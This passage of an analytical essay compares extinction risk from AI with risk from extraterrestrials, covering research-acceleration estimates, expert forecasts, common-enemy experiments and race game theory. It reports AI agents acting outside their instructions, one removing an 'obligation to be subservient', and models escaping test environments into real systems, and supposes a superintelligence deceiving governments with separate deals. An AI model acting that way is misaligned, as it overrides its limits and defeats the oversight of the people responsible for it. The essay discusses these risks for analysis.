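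The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides the future sharply into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. They expect a long period in which AIs are about that powerful and people learn from mistakes. Such a period would help if people noticed problems in time and were willing to act on them. It would help less against growing dependence on AI, because there might never be a single alarming event.

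Nielsen thinks the focus on rogue AI is a mistake, because the underlying danger is the power AI confers, whoever wields it. His example is a cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause the apocalypse and had enough sarin, by one historian's account, to kill over four million people, but it lacked the skill to use it effectively. An AI could supply that skill without having any goals of its own, so this route to catastrophe does not depend on Ngo's claims about agents and misalignment. The nearest extraterrestrial equivalent is a signal containing instructions for a weapon.

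### The evidence in late 2026

The best recent evidence about the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

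The estimate is rough. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

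If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power:

growth in capabilities = growth from algorithms + growth from computing power

Suppose computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, or triple what they did before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times as much labour and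 tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

The model is sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms have to contribute 1.8 units instead of three, and labour increases about threefold instead of ninefold. Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" of the doubling leads to superintelligence within a year, since better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. She is right to call it naive, because it relies on a single year of faster progress. Even so, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra judged from METR's findings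 that the company had already crossed that threshold.

Faster progress makes superintelligence more likely to arrive soon but does not show that it would be misaligned. The evidence on misalignment comes mostly from accidents. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of agents acting outside their instructions, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). One agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". By 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two of them as critical, but months passed before it discovered or disclosed them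 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

These incidents make it harder to argue that misalignment is purely theoretical, but they are far from a takeover, and none of them shows an AI with a long-term plan. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that a company found faults and reported them, as they would expect. The delays weaken their case, though, because people can't learn from mistakes they haven't noticed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

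### Estimates and their critics

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes both men and a colleague who said senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones. Paul Christiano, who developed a standard method for training chatbots with human feedback, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

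In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such numbers, which make a guess sound scientific. Hinton's figures illustrate the problem. Besides his estimate of 10% to 20% within 30 years, MIRI quotes him as saying 10% within 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50%. Shendruk herself gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Axios reports that critics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Those motives might explain a company's press release, but they don't explain well why someone would resign.

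Barnett and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that nobody can test a theory of doom if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They were answering Yudkowsky and Soares, months before Hubinger gave his figure, but the objection applies to him too. Humanity's survival to 2036 would hardly favour a confident sceptic over Hubinger, because the sceptic would have given it a nearly 100% chance and Hubinger up to 90%, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if humanity had died out.

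The steps leading to a catastrophe are easier to test than the catastrophe itself. Researchers can measure whether progress is accelerating, how often agents break rules and whether they resist correction. METR's results count against the view that AI has no effect on the speed of research. If incidents become rarer as agents become more capable, that would be a reason to worry less.

Some people who doubt the warnings, including Erdil, also expect AI to develop more slowly. Slower progress would leave more time to find and correct faults, but a forecast of AI's abilities isn't enough to predict whether it will kill anyone.

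Surveys cover more people but measure slightly different things. Rendall and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent of the researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI could still fail to gain power. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could favour a slowdown because of a 2% risk, a 50% risk or unemployment, so this result cannot confirm Hubinger's number, but it does suggest that unease is common well beyond his colleagues.

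More information might narrow the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom in their values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares on the same two questions.

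### Comparing the odds

The estimates for AI and for extraterrestrials are made in different ways. Hubinger's is a judgement about a process under way. He can examine the systems as they improve and revise his figure when something surprises him, but he has no record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. His figure also depends on what people do next, since a treaty or a technical breakthrough would lower it. The extraterrestrial figures come from priors (assumptions made before seeing any evidence) about a population that nobody has observed. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed, for example, that an arrival was equally likely at any time in four billion years. Their result is only as reliable as those assumptions, even if the arithmetic looks more rigorous than a researcher's hunch, and another year of watching the sky will barely change it.

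| | Extraterrestrial intelligence | AI made by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 1 in 200 million to 1 in 400 million per decade for a random arrival; unknown for visitors attracted by human signals | More than 10% within a decade according to Hubinger; critics doubt that any figure means much |
| Warning time | Hours for a fast probe, perhaps thousands of years for a distant wave, none for hidden machines already here | Under a year on Cotra's naive extrapolation; about 21 years to 2047, by which the experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks |
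| Visibility | No confirmed sign so far | Products are public, but companies keep unreleased models and much of the evidence private, and a system's goals are hard to check |
| Gradualness | Probably sudden once something arrives, though a message could come long before | Disputed: a sharp threshold, or years of growing power and dependence |

The probabilities in the table differ by a factor of at least 20 million. That gap is wide enough to survive large errors, though it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. If Hubinger's estimate is a thousand times too high, AI is still at least 20,000 times as likely to kill everyone this decade as aliens are to arrive at random. Earth's late formation suggests that the chance of a sterilizing event is at most about 1 in 100 million per decade. To consider an AI takeover that unlikely, a sceptic would have to give each of Ngo's four claims a chance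 of only about 1%. Barnett and colleagues make the much weaker claim that catastrophe is not near-certain.

Visitors who come because they noticed human technology are harder to rule out, but few could arrive soon. They would have to live within about 55 light years of Earth and travel at nearly the speed of light to have heard a broadcast from the 1920s and get here by 2036.

People can already see AI coming, unlike any aliens, but they do not know when it will become dangerous or whether they would recognize the moment. Ngo uses Russell's imagined message from space to argue that this uncertainty does not justify inaction. Even if people doubted that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, they should still put a lot of effort into preparing. But Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety would still be a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%.

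On present evidence, AI is by far the more likely danger and probably the nearer one, but this is a difference of degree. It disappears in the matched cases of the probe and the laboratory, so any difference in kind would have to lie elsewhere. If astronomers found a hostile probe on its way to Earth, the actual gap in odds and timing could narrow immediately, but the origin of each danger would not change.

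## Would humanity unite against an extraterrestrial threat?

On 21 September 1987, President Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that people forget how much they have in common and perhaps need "some outside, universal threat" to remind them. He said he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. That sentence became famous, and it is a good short statement of the cooperation claim. In the next sentence, which is less well known, he asked, "is not an alien force already among us?" (Reagan Library, 1987), meaning war and the threat of war. He was using the aliens to argue that people should unite against a danger of their own making, so he presumably thought they could.

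Reagan used the same speech to condemn the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. But he also announced that Washington and Moscow had agreed in principle to eliminate a class of nuclear weapons. They signed the treaty that December, so the two rivals were able to cooperate against a shared danger without an extraterrestrial threat.

When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in Geneva in November 1985, he asked him to think how easy their talks would be if another species threatened the world. Reagan described the exchange to pupils at a Maryland high school about two weeks after coming home (Reagan Library, 1985). Gorbachev gave his own account in a speech of February 1987, printed in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 February 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (1987). He did not dispute that their countries would unite to repel an invasion, but he thought it premature to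 worry about one and more important to remove the nuclear threat. Reagan made the same point about the danger already among us seven months later.

By 2009 Gorbachev remembered the conversation differently. Oneindia's *Gorbachev agreed to help Reagan fight off an attack from aliens* (2009) quotes him as saying that Reagan asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States, and that he answered, "No doubt about it." Only their interpreters were with them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*, so it is hard to tell which version is right.

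An alien threat to the whole Earth would force both superpowers to respond, but if aliens attacked only the United States, the Soviet Union could stay out and let its main rival lose. A promise to help in that case would be much better evidence that humanity would unite, but both accounts from the 1980s describe a threat to everyone. In either case, making the promise required no sacrifice.

### Experiments on common enemies

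The common-enemy effect is social scientists' term for the tendency to cooperate more when facing a shared threat. The sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser described how an enemy makes a group more cohesive. Uniting humanity would be harder because an alien threat would have to bring together groups that are already rivals.

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied both kinds of cooperation at American summer camps. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes the first camp, which he ran in 1949 with 24 boys aged about 12. He let them make friends, then split them into two groups of 12, separating the new friends. The groups lived apart until each had its own leader, rules and friendships, and then they competed. Competition increased solidarity within each group, but it also led to more insults and fights between the groups.

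At Robbers Cave in Oklahoma in 1954, Sherif's staff assigned 22 boys to two teams, the Rattlers and the Eagles, encouraged a rivalry between them, and then tried to reconcile them. Bringing the teams together did little good. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* reports that giving them goals neither team could reach alone worked far better. For example, the staff interrupted the camp's drinking water, suggested that vandals might have done it, and let the boys look for the fault together. This is decent evidence that a shared problem can reduce hostility, but weaker evidence about a shared enemy, because the boys never met any vandals they had to fight or could make a deal with.

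*The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) casts doubt on even the more modest result. The staff were supposed to observe, but they manipulated scores to keep the contest close, supplied the matches that boys used to burn a flag, and let the Eagles win because they feared the team would otherwise want to go home. Sherif had already tried the experiment in 1953 and failed. A review in *Australian Book Review* of Perry's later book describes that study as "aborted and then suppressed". The boys had become friends before the staff separated them, and they resented the separation. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and one boy found a notebook that confirmed a rumour that the adults expected them to fight. Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other.

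Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who observed that the camps contained three groups, counting the experimenters. If so, the failed camp may be the better example of a common enemy, since its two teams shared a grievance against the staff who were trying to set them against each other. But it is only one camp, and its boys had started as friends, unlike the superpowers.

Later experiments have controlled the threat more carefully. Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Anticipatory threat mitigates the breakdown of group cooperation*, put 105 people into groups of three. In each round everyone received 10 units of money and chose how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the three players. A player got back only 0.5 for each unit contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In some blocks of ten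 rounds the players knew that they might all receive an unpleasant electric shock at any moment, and in others they received only a mild stimulation or nothing.

Contributions usually fall as people see others holding back, but they fell more slowly under the threat of shocks. The odds that a player contributed nothing were about 44% lower than in the safe condition. The players could not prevent the shocks, so fear alone seems to have made them more cooperative. But the effect disappeared when the players repeated the three conditions. Lojowska and colleagues suggest that failed cooperation earlier in the session may have overridden it. This is a bad sign for any alliance that has to last the twenty years a probe might take to arrive.

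The players were also individuals, whereas defending the Earth would require states to cooperate. In *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, Van Lange and Bergmann (2026) draw on decades of research to argue that individuals often cooperate, but that cooperation between groups breaks down more easily. Fear might well unite the citizens of each country without uniting the countries, as it did with the two groups of boys in 1949.

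### Why an intelligent enemy might be easier to unite against

Part of the effect may not depend on emotions. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012) show in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* that an intelligent attacker can give purely self-interested defenders a reason to cooperate that a natural disaster would not.

In their model, two defenders share something valuable, and each decides whether to pay for protection. A single attack on an unprotected defender destroys the whole resource for both. A natural disaster strikes one of them at random, while an intelligent attacker looks for the one without protection. Suppose the resource is worth 30 to each defender and protection costs 20. Their payoffs are then:

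| | Natural disaster | Intelligent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay for protection | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one pays | −5 for the one who pays, 15 for the other | −20 for the one who pays, 0 for the other |
| Neither pays | 0 each | 0 each |

When two defenders face a natural disaster, each does better by not contributing to the defence, whatever the other does. If the other contributes, a defender that keeps its own contribution raises its payoff from 10 to 15, because the disaster has only an even chance of striking the unprotected side. Both therefore withhold and end up with nothing, which is a prisoner's dilemma. An intelligent attacker, by contrast, always finds the unprotected side, so a defender that stops contributing loses everything, and both will contribute if each expects the other to.

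However, if each defender expects the other not to contribute, neither will. With these numbers, a defender should contribute only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Not contributing is the safer choice, just as striking first was for two wary civilizations. An intelligent enemy therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

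Cooperation is harder to guarantee when more countries must take part. If one unprotected country were enough to let the attacker in, all 193 members of the United Nations would have to join the defense. Even if each country decided independently and was 99% likely to join, the chance that all of them would join is only about 14%.

De Jaegher and Hoyer draw two further conclusions that weaken the case for expecting unity. First, an attacker does better if it can commit to striking at random, because the defenders then go back to leaving the work to each other. Aliens who understood this might try to make their attacks look like accidents. Second, a government that wants its citizens to cooperate may prefer not to tell them whether they face an enemy or an accident. People who know this might reasonably doubt an official announcement of an alien threat.

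De Jaegher (2021) reviews this and other explanations in *Common-enemy effects*, including the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In the models where a threat makes everyone's effort more critical, a harsher threat can either increase or reduce cooperation. It makes breaking up a complete defence more harmful, but it also makes a lone defender's effort less useful. Among similar defenders for whom defending is a heavy burden, the first effect can produce cooperation where there was none. A defender much stronger than the rest might have carried a heavy burden to protect everyone by itself, and a harsher threat can lead it to give up.

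In *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023) similarly find that when an enemy attacks the links between players, the threat can encourage them to build an efficient network. But it can also make the network fall apart, because the enemy automatically targets any link that only one side has paid for. The first government to organize resistance might be targeted in the same way.

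### When a state would join and when it would change sides

The attacker in De Jaegher and Hoyer's first model can only attack, but a real newcomer could also offer some governments a deal, and they might accept. Political scientists call this bandwagoning, or siding with a stronger power for safety or gain instead of joining others against it. Stephen Walt, who studied alliances in the Middle East, argued in 1987 that states usually resist a threatening power, but that weak states without reliable allies are the most likely to bandwagon.

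A simple model can include such offers. Suppose that ten powers could defend the Earth and that the defence succeeds only if at least six contribute. Five have already committed themselves, so the sixth decides the outcome. It should join if

value of survival − cost of contributing > value of a private deal.

Suppose survival as an independent state is worth 100 and contributing to the defence reduces that by 30, so joining is worth 70. The newcomer promises the sixth power safety and some new technology, together worth 80. If the sixth power sees only an even chance that the newcomer will keep its word, the deal is worth 40, so it joins the defence, which succeeds.

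Now suppose that the newcomer made a similar promise to a small country last year and has kept it so far. This makes the newcomer slightly more believable, though no weaker or kinder. The sixth power becomes 90% confident in the offer, which raises the offer's value to 72. The sixth power then bandwagons, the defence fails, and the other five have each spent 30 for nothing.

The sixth power's choice also depends on the chance of winning. If the defence would succeed only 60% of the time even with six contributors, joining is worth 60 − 30 = 30. That is less than 40, the value of the doubtful deal, so the sixth power takes even that deal. It would join only if it put the chance of success above 70%.

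This assumes that the sixth power knows its choice is decisive. A power can save its 30 and let the others defend it if six of them have already committed, but its contribution would be wasted if only four have. Every government therefore has to guess what the others will do, and early public commitments that are hard to reverse would help a lot. The newcomer needs to win over only five of the ten, and it can offer each of them something that belongs to the other powers.

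It is unclear whether aliens could make believable promises. If Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right that distant civilizations could never be sure what each other's messages mean, aliens would also find it hard to divide humanity from afar. Aliens in orbit would find it easier, because they could reward one country and destroy another while everyone watched.

### Alliances, Covid-19 and conquests

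Realists hold that states look after their own security because no higher authority will do it for them. They think great powers would probably coordinate in public against an alien threat, but that each would privately try to get the alien technology first, leave the burden of defense to others, and keep open the option of a separate deal with the aliens.

The Second World War fits that forecast well. In August 1939 the Soviet Union made a deal with Germany, the most dangerous power in Europe, and took part of Poland in return. Germany broke the deal 22 months later by invading. The Soviet Union then fought alongside Britain and the United States, despite years of mutual hostility, and together they won. During the war, Britain and the United States tried to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union, which was spying on the project. The alliance broke down soon after the war, but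 defenders of the cooperation claim can fairly say that even a suspicious and temporary alliance was enough to win.

Covid-19 is the most recent threat to reach almost everybody, and the response was much less united than Reagan's speech would suggest. By late April 2020, some 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical supplies. In July, the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but reached its first billion only in January 2022, while rich countries bought more than they needed. Scientists cooperated better. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, and others had working vaccines before the end of the year.

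This is a fair warning but an imperfect test, because the virus was a natural threat in De Jaegher and Hoyer's sense. It did not target gaps in a defence, and a country could partly protect itself by closing its borders. It also killed a small minority of those it infected. Their model predicts that people would leave much of the work to others against such a threat, and many governments did. An alien attacker that exploited every gap would give governments a stronger reason to cooperate.

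Covid-19 also complicates the idea that an outside threat makes people see themselves as one group. VoxEU's *The effect of calamities and shared identity on altruism and reciprocity* notes that people are more likely to help victims of a catastrophe who share part of their identity. Aliens might make "human" feel like such an identity, as Reagan expected. However, the virus was also a nonhuman threat, and the American and Chinese governments still blamed each other for it. People would surely also want to know who was responsible if aliens came in response to a message somebody had sent.

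Conquests come closer to an alien invasion because the newcomers could plan and bargain. Hawking compared alien visitors to Columbus, but what happened after Columbus is evidence against the claim that humanity would cooperate. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, who had never seen Europeans or horses before he arrived. They fought him at first, then chose to join him against the Aztecs, with whom they had a much older quarrel.

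The Spanish crown rewarded the Tlaxcalans with privileges that other peoples did not get, but European diseases still killed huge numbers of them. Mir Jafar, who commanded troops for the ruler of Bengal, gained less from his bargain. He made a secret deal with the British East India Company and held back his troops at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The company made him ruler, then removed him three years later.

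Unlike the peoples of Mexico, humans might think of themselves as a single group, because the difference between humans and aliens would be much more obvious. That might make siding with the aliens shameful as well as risky. But governments that feared each other would still have the same incentives to do so, and some might decide that a distant civilization was less of a threat than the army across the border.

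Successful conquests are also a biased sample, because invasions that met a united defence were more likely to fail. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC, about 31 cities resisted together and won, although Thebes and others sided with the Persians. A defence can therefore succeed without everyone if enough of the strongest powers take part. Athens and Sparta led the Greek resistance but were at war with each other within about twenty years.

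### What unity would require, and whether it would help

In the model and in the historical cases, unity is most likely when a threat has four features. It has to be visible, so that governments agree about what they face and expect each other to act. It has to be obviously hostile, because a newcomer with unclear aims gives everyone a reason to wait or negotiate. It has to threaten every country, so that none can buy or hide its way to safety. And people have to believe they can still resist it, or paying for a defence will seem pointless.

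Few of the possible alien threats would be visible, clearly hostile, dangerous to everyone and possible to stop. Machines already hidden in the solar system would go unseen. The visitors Harari imagines, who cure cancer and end up in charge, would not look hostile until it was too late, and many people would probably welcome them. A hostile signal might reach one laboratory whose government hoped to profit from it. A wave of probes that dismantled planets would clearly threaten everyone, but it might be unstoppable by the time anyone saw it. The threat most likely to unite humanity is a single attacking craft that astronomers detect years in advance and that human technology could plausibly destroy. Even then, people would have to keep up the effort long after the first shock had worn off.

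An intelligent newcomer could also affect these conditions deliberately. To prevent an alliance, it could conceal its aims, spare some countries and keep a few early promises. A superintelligence could offer each government a different deal and convince each that the others had already accepted. Human unity would then depend partly on how well the opponent understood people.

Unity would help little against a vastly stronger opponent. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output, so a perfectly united humanity would have about four times the country's resources. An opponent a thousand times as strong as the United States would still be 250 times as strong as all of humanity. Baum and colleagues expected humans to lose almost any fight with a civilization able to reach Earth, and four times the resources would not change that. Unity would help much more against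 Korhonen's moderately advanced neighbour, or against a single damaged or poorly armed probe.

Besides fighting together, people could agree on who speaks for Earth and stop anyone from sending an unapproved reply. They could also build refuges that no single country would pay for, or refuse separate deals to get better terms for everyone. Humans could do these things without matching the newcomer's strength, but nearly everyone would have to keep to the agreement, which is difficult when a single powerful transmitter is enough to send a message.

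If the newcomer clearly meant to exterminate everyone, governments would lose most of their usual reasons for staying out of a joint defence. A private deal with the newcomer would be worthless, and so would any money saved for afterwards. Joining would make sense even if the defence had only a 5% chance of success, so humanity could unite as Reagan imagined and still have a 95% chance of losing.

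## Why is it harder to unite against the danger from AI?

People would have little reason to side with aliens unless the aliens offered somebody a deal, but they have reasons to support AI long before it could threaten them. Companies earn money by building it, customers get useful work out of it, and governments hope it will put them ahead of their rivals. A catastrophe, though, would harm everyone, including billions of people who never made any money from AI.

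### Why so many people want more of it

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) describes them as fierce competitors that were also trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies, a race the Trump administration was keen to win. Rendall and colleagues quote the president's statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Governments that think this way may tolerate a high risk of losing control of AI because they consider losing to a rival even worse. Rendall and colleagues also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

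Some people want to race to develop AI for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan needs a government that cares about safety, which they see little sign of, and needs China not to attack before it falls too far behind.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a related reason to keep building AI. In an essay called "An Alien Mind", which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, he compares AI to an alien life form and warns against assuming that it follows human principles. Yet he thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems". Hardly anyone would invite more aliens to defend against an alien invasion, but the equivalent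 is at least arguable for AI, since a well-behaved model might be the best protection against a badly behaved one. So people who agree that the danger is grave can disagree about whether to build more AI or less.

People also find it hard to treat AI as an enemy while it is doing their work. By OpenAI's measure, its research organization was using 3.1 days of effort from AI agents for every day of human labour by August 2026, so switching the agents off would feel like losing most of the staff.

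AI also did not arrive on a single day. Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models had escaped from their test environments and got into real computer systems. The companies paused some evaluations and added safeguards. If an alien craft had done the same, people would probably have called that the day the aliens arrived, but most people regard a misbehaving AI model as a faulty product that its maker should fix.

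People do organize against the parts of AI they can see. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. This opposition is mostly about power bills rather than extinction. In one survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices.

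### A model of the race

Suppose that ten developers can each build a more powerful AI. Going ahead earns a developer 5. It also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which every developer loses 100. One percent of 100 is 1, so going ahead costs the developer itself only 1 on average. It comes out 4 better off than if it had held back, whatever the others do:

| How many of the other nine go ahead | Payoff from going ahead | Payoff from holding back |
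|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Five | −1 | −5 |
| All nine | −5 | −9 |

All ten therefore go ahead. The chance of catastrophe reaches 10%, giving each developer an expected loss of 10 and a net result of 5 − 10 = −5. If none had gone ahead, each would have had 0. Each developer gains 5 by doing 10 units of expected harm to the group, but bears only a tenth of that harm itself. The model also leaves out everyone else on Earth, who would face the same catastrophe without gaining anything.

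This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two defenders who face a natural disaster, because one developer's restraint only reduces the risk from 10% to 9%. In this model, a developer who calls for a slowdown while building AI as fast as possible need not be a hypocrite. It may sincerely prefer that everyone stop (0) rather than that everyone build (−5), and still see that stopping alone would leave it with −9.

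In reality, most of the prize may go to whoever finishes first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even likely winners should then prefer a joint slowdown, because a catastrophe would harm them too and nobody knows in advance who will win. That seems right, but a single large prize also makes a slowdown more fragile. If each developer's 5 is really a one-in-ten chance of winning 50, and nine of them stop, the tenth can take the whole 50.

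In the model, developers would stop if the catastrophe were bad enough. If everyone stood to lose 600 instead of 100, a developer would lose 6 by going ahead and gain only 5, so even a selfish one would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, and a larger potential loss is one way this might happen.

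*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe hits all players equally, so the risk cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy. For example, a developer might be certain that if it waits, a rival will deploy next month. If whoever deploys first gains 50 and the chance of disaster is 10% either way, deploying first is better by 50, whether a disaster would reduce the developer's payoff by 100 or by a million.

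The two results differ because of what each developer believes its own restraint would achieve. Greater fear should eventually make developers stop if they think stopping makes the world safer, but it has no effect if they think a rival would just build the same thing and take the rewards.

Much therefore depends on whether the rivals are racing. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that American actors have constructed almost the whole story of China racing to superintelligence. They doubt that China is racing now but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep acting as though it were. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme, so a lack of public evidence will do little to reassure an American official who fears one.

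A fine of more than 4 for going ahead would end the race without anyone having to pay it. A national regulator can impose such a fine on companies, but no authority can reliably impose one on great powers. Rendall and colleagues add that states may refuse the monitoring a treaty would need, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

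An agreement does not have to include everyone, though. If six of the ten developers make a binding promise to stop, the other four create a 4% risk, and each of the six gets −4 instead of −5. But the four that continue get 1 each, so every member of the agreement would rather be outside it. And if each of the six also loses more than 1 by falling behind, they end up worse off than if all ten had kept racing. American arguments about China are largely about how big that loss would be.

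Safety research could help even if no developer stops. If shared research reduced the risk that each developer adds from 1 percentage point to 0.4, all ten could go ahead and each would have a net gain of 5 − 4 = 1. Rendall and colleagues think such collaboration might succeed even if limits on development fail. However, a race encourages secrecy and draws time and money away from safety, which makes this collaboration, the most promising remedy, harder to carry out.

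### When one wrong judgement is enough

Part of the problem would remain even if no one were greedy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone cares only about the common good and any member can take an action that affects them all. If the action is harmful, most members will probably see that. But the more people who could act, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

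If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be safe, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 100 actors each have an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is true even if the actors are not biased towards optimism. Some will be too cautious, but their caution has no effect once somebody else has gone ahead.

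Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits there. Austin thought a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is closer to the AI race. In 1939 he realized that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

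The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the actors make mistakes independently. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use similar tests, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. If all 100 actors always made the same mistakes together, the chance would be only 1%. The true chance for a single decision would be somewhere in between, but developers face a new decision with every model they train.

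The formula applies equally to METI. If 100 groups each had a transmitter powerful enough to reach other stars, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe to use, the chance that at least one would signal to a dangerous civilization would also be 63%. This is the strongest argument against METI, and it would hold even if every enthusiast meant well. METI is probably closer to Bostrom and colleagues' example than AI is, because few people stand to make a fortune by sending a message. An AI developer can honestly but mistakenly believe that its model is safe and also have a financial reason not to look for the mistake.

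A remedy that requires everyone's consent is more likely to fail as the number of parties grows, because any one of them can block it. The same was true of a planetary defence that every country had to join. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An agreement that can work with only six of ten developers is much less vulnerable to this problem.

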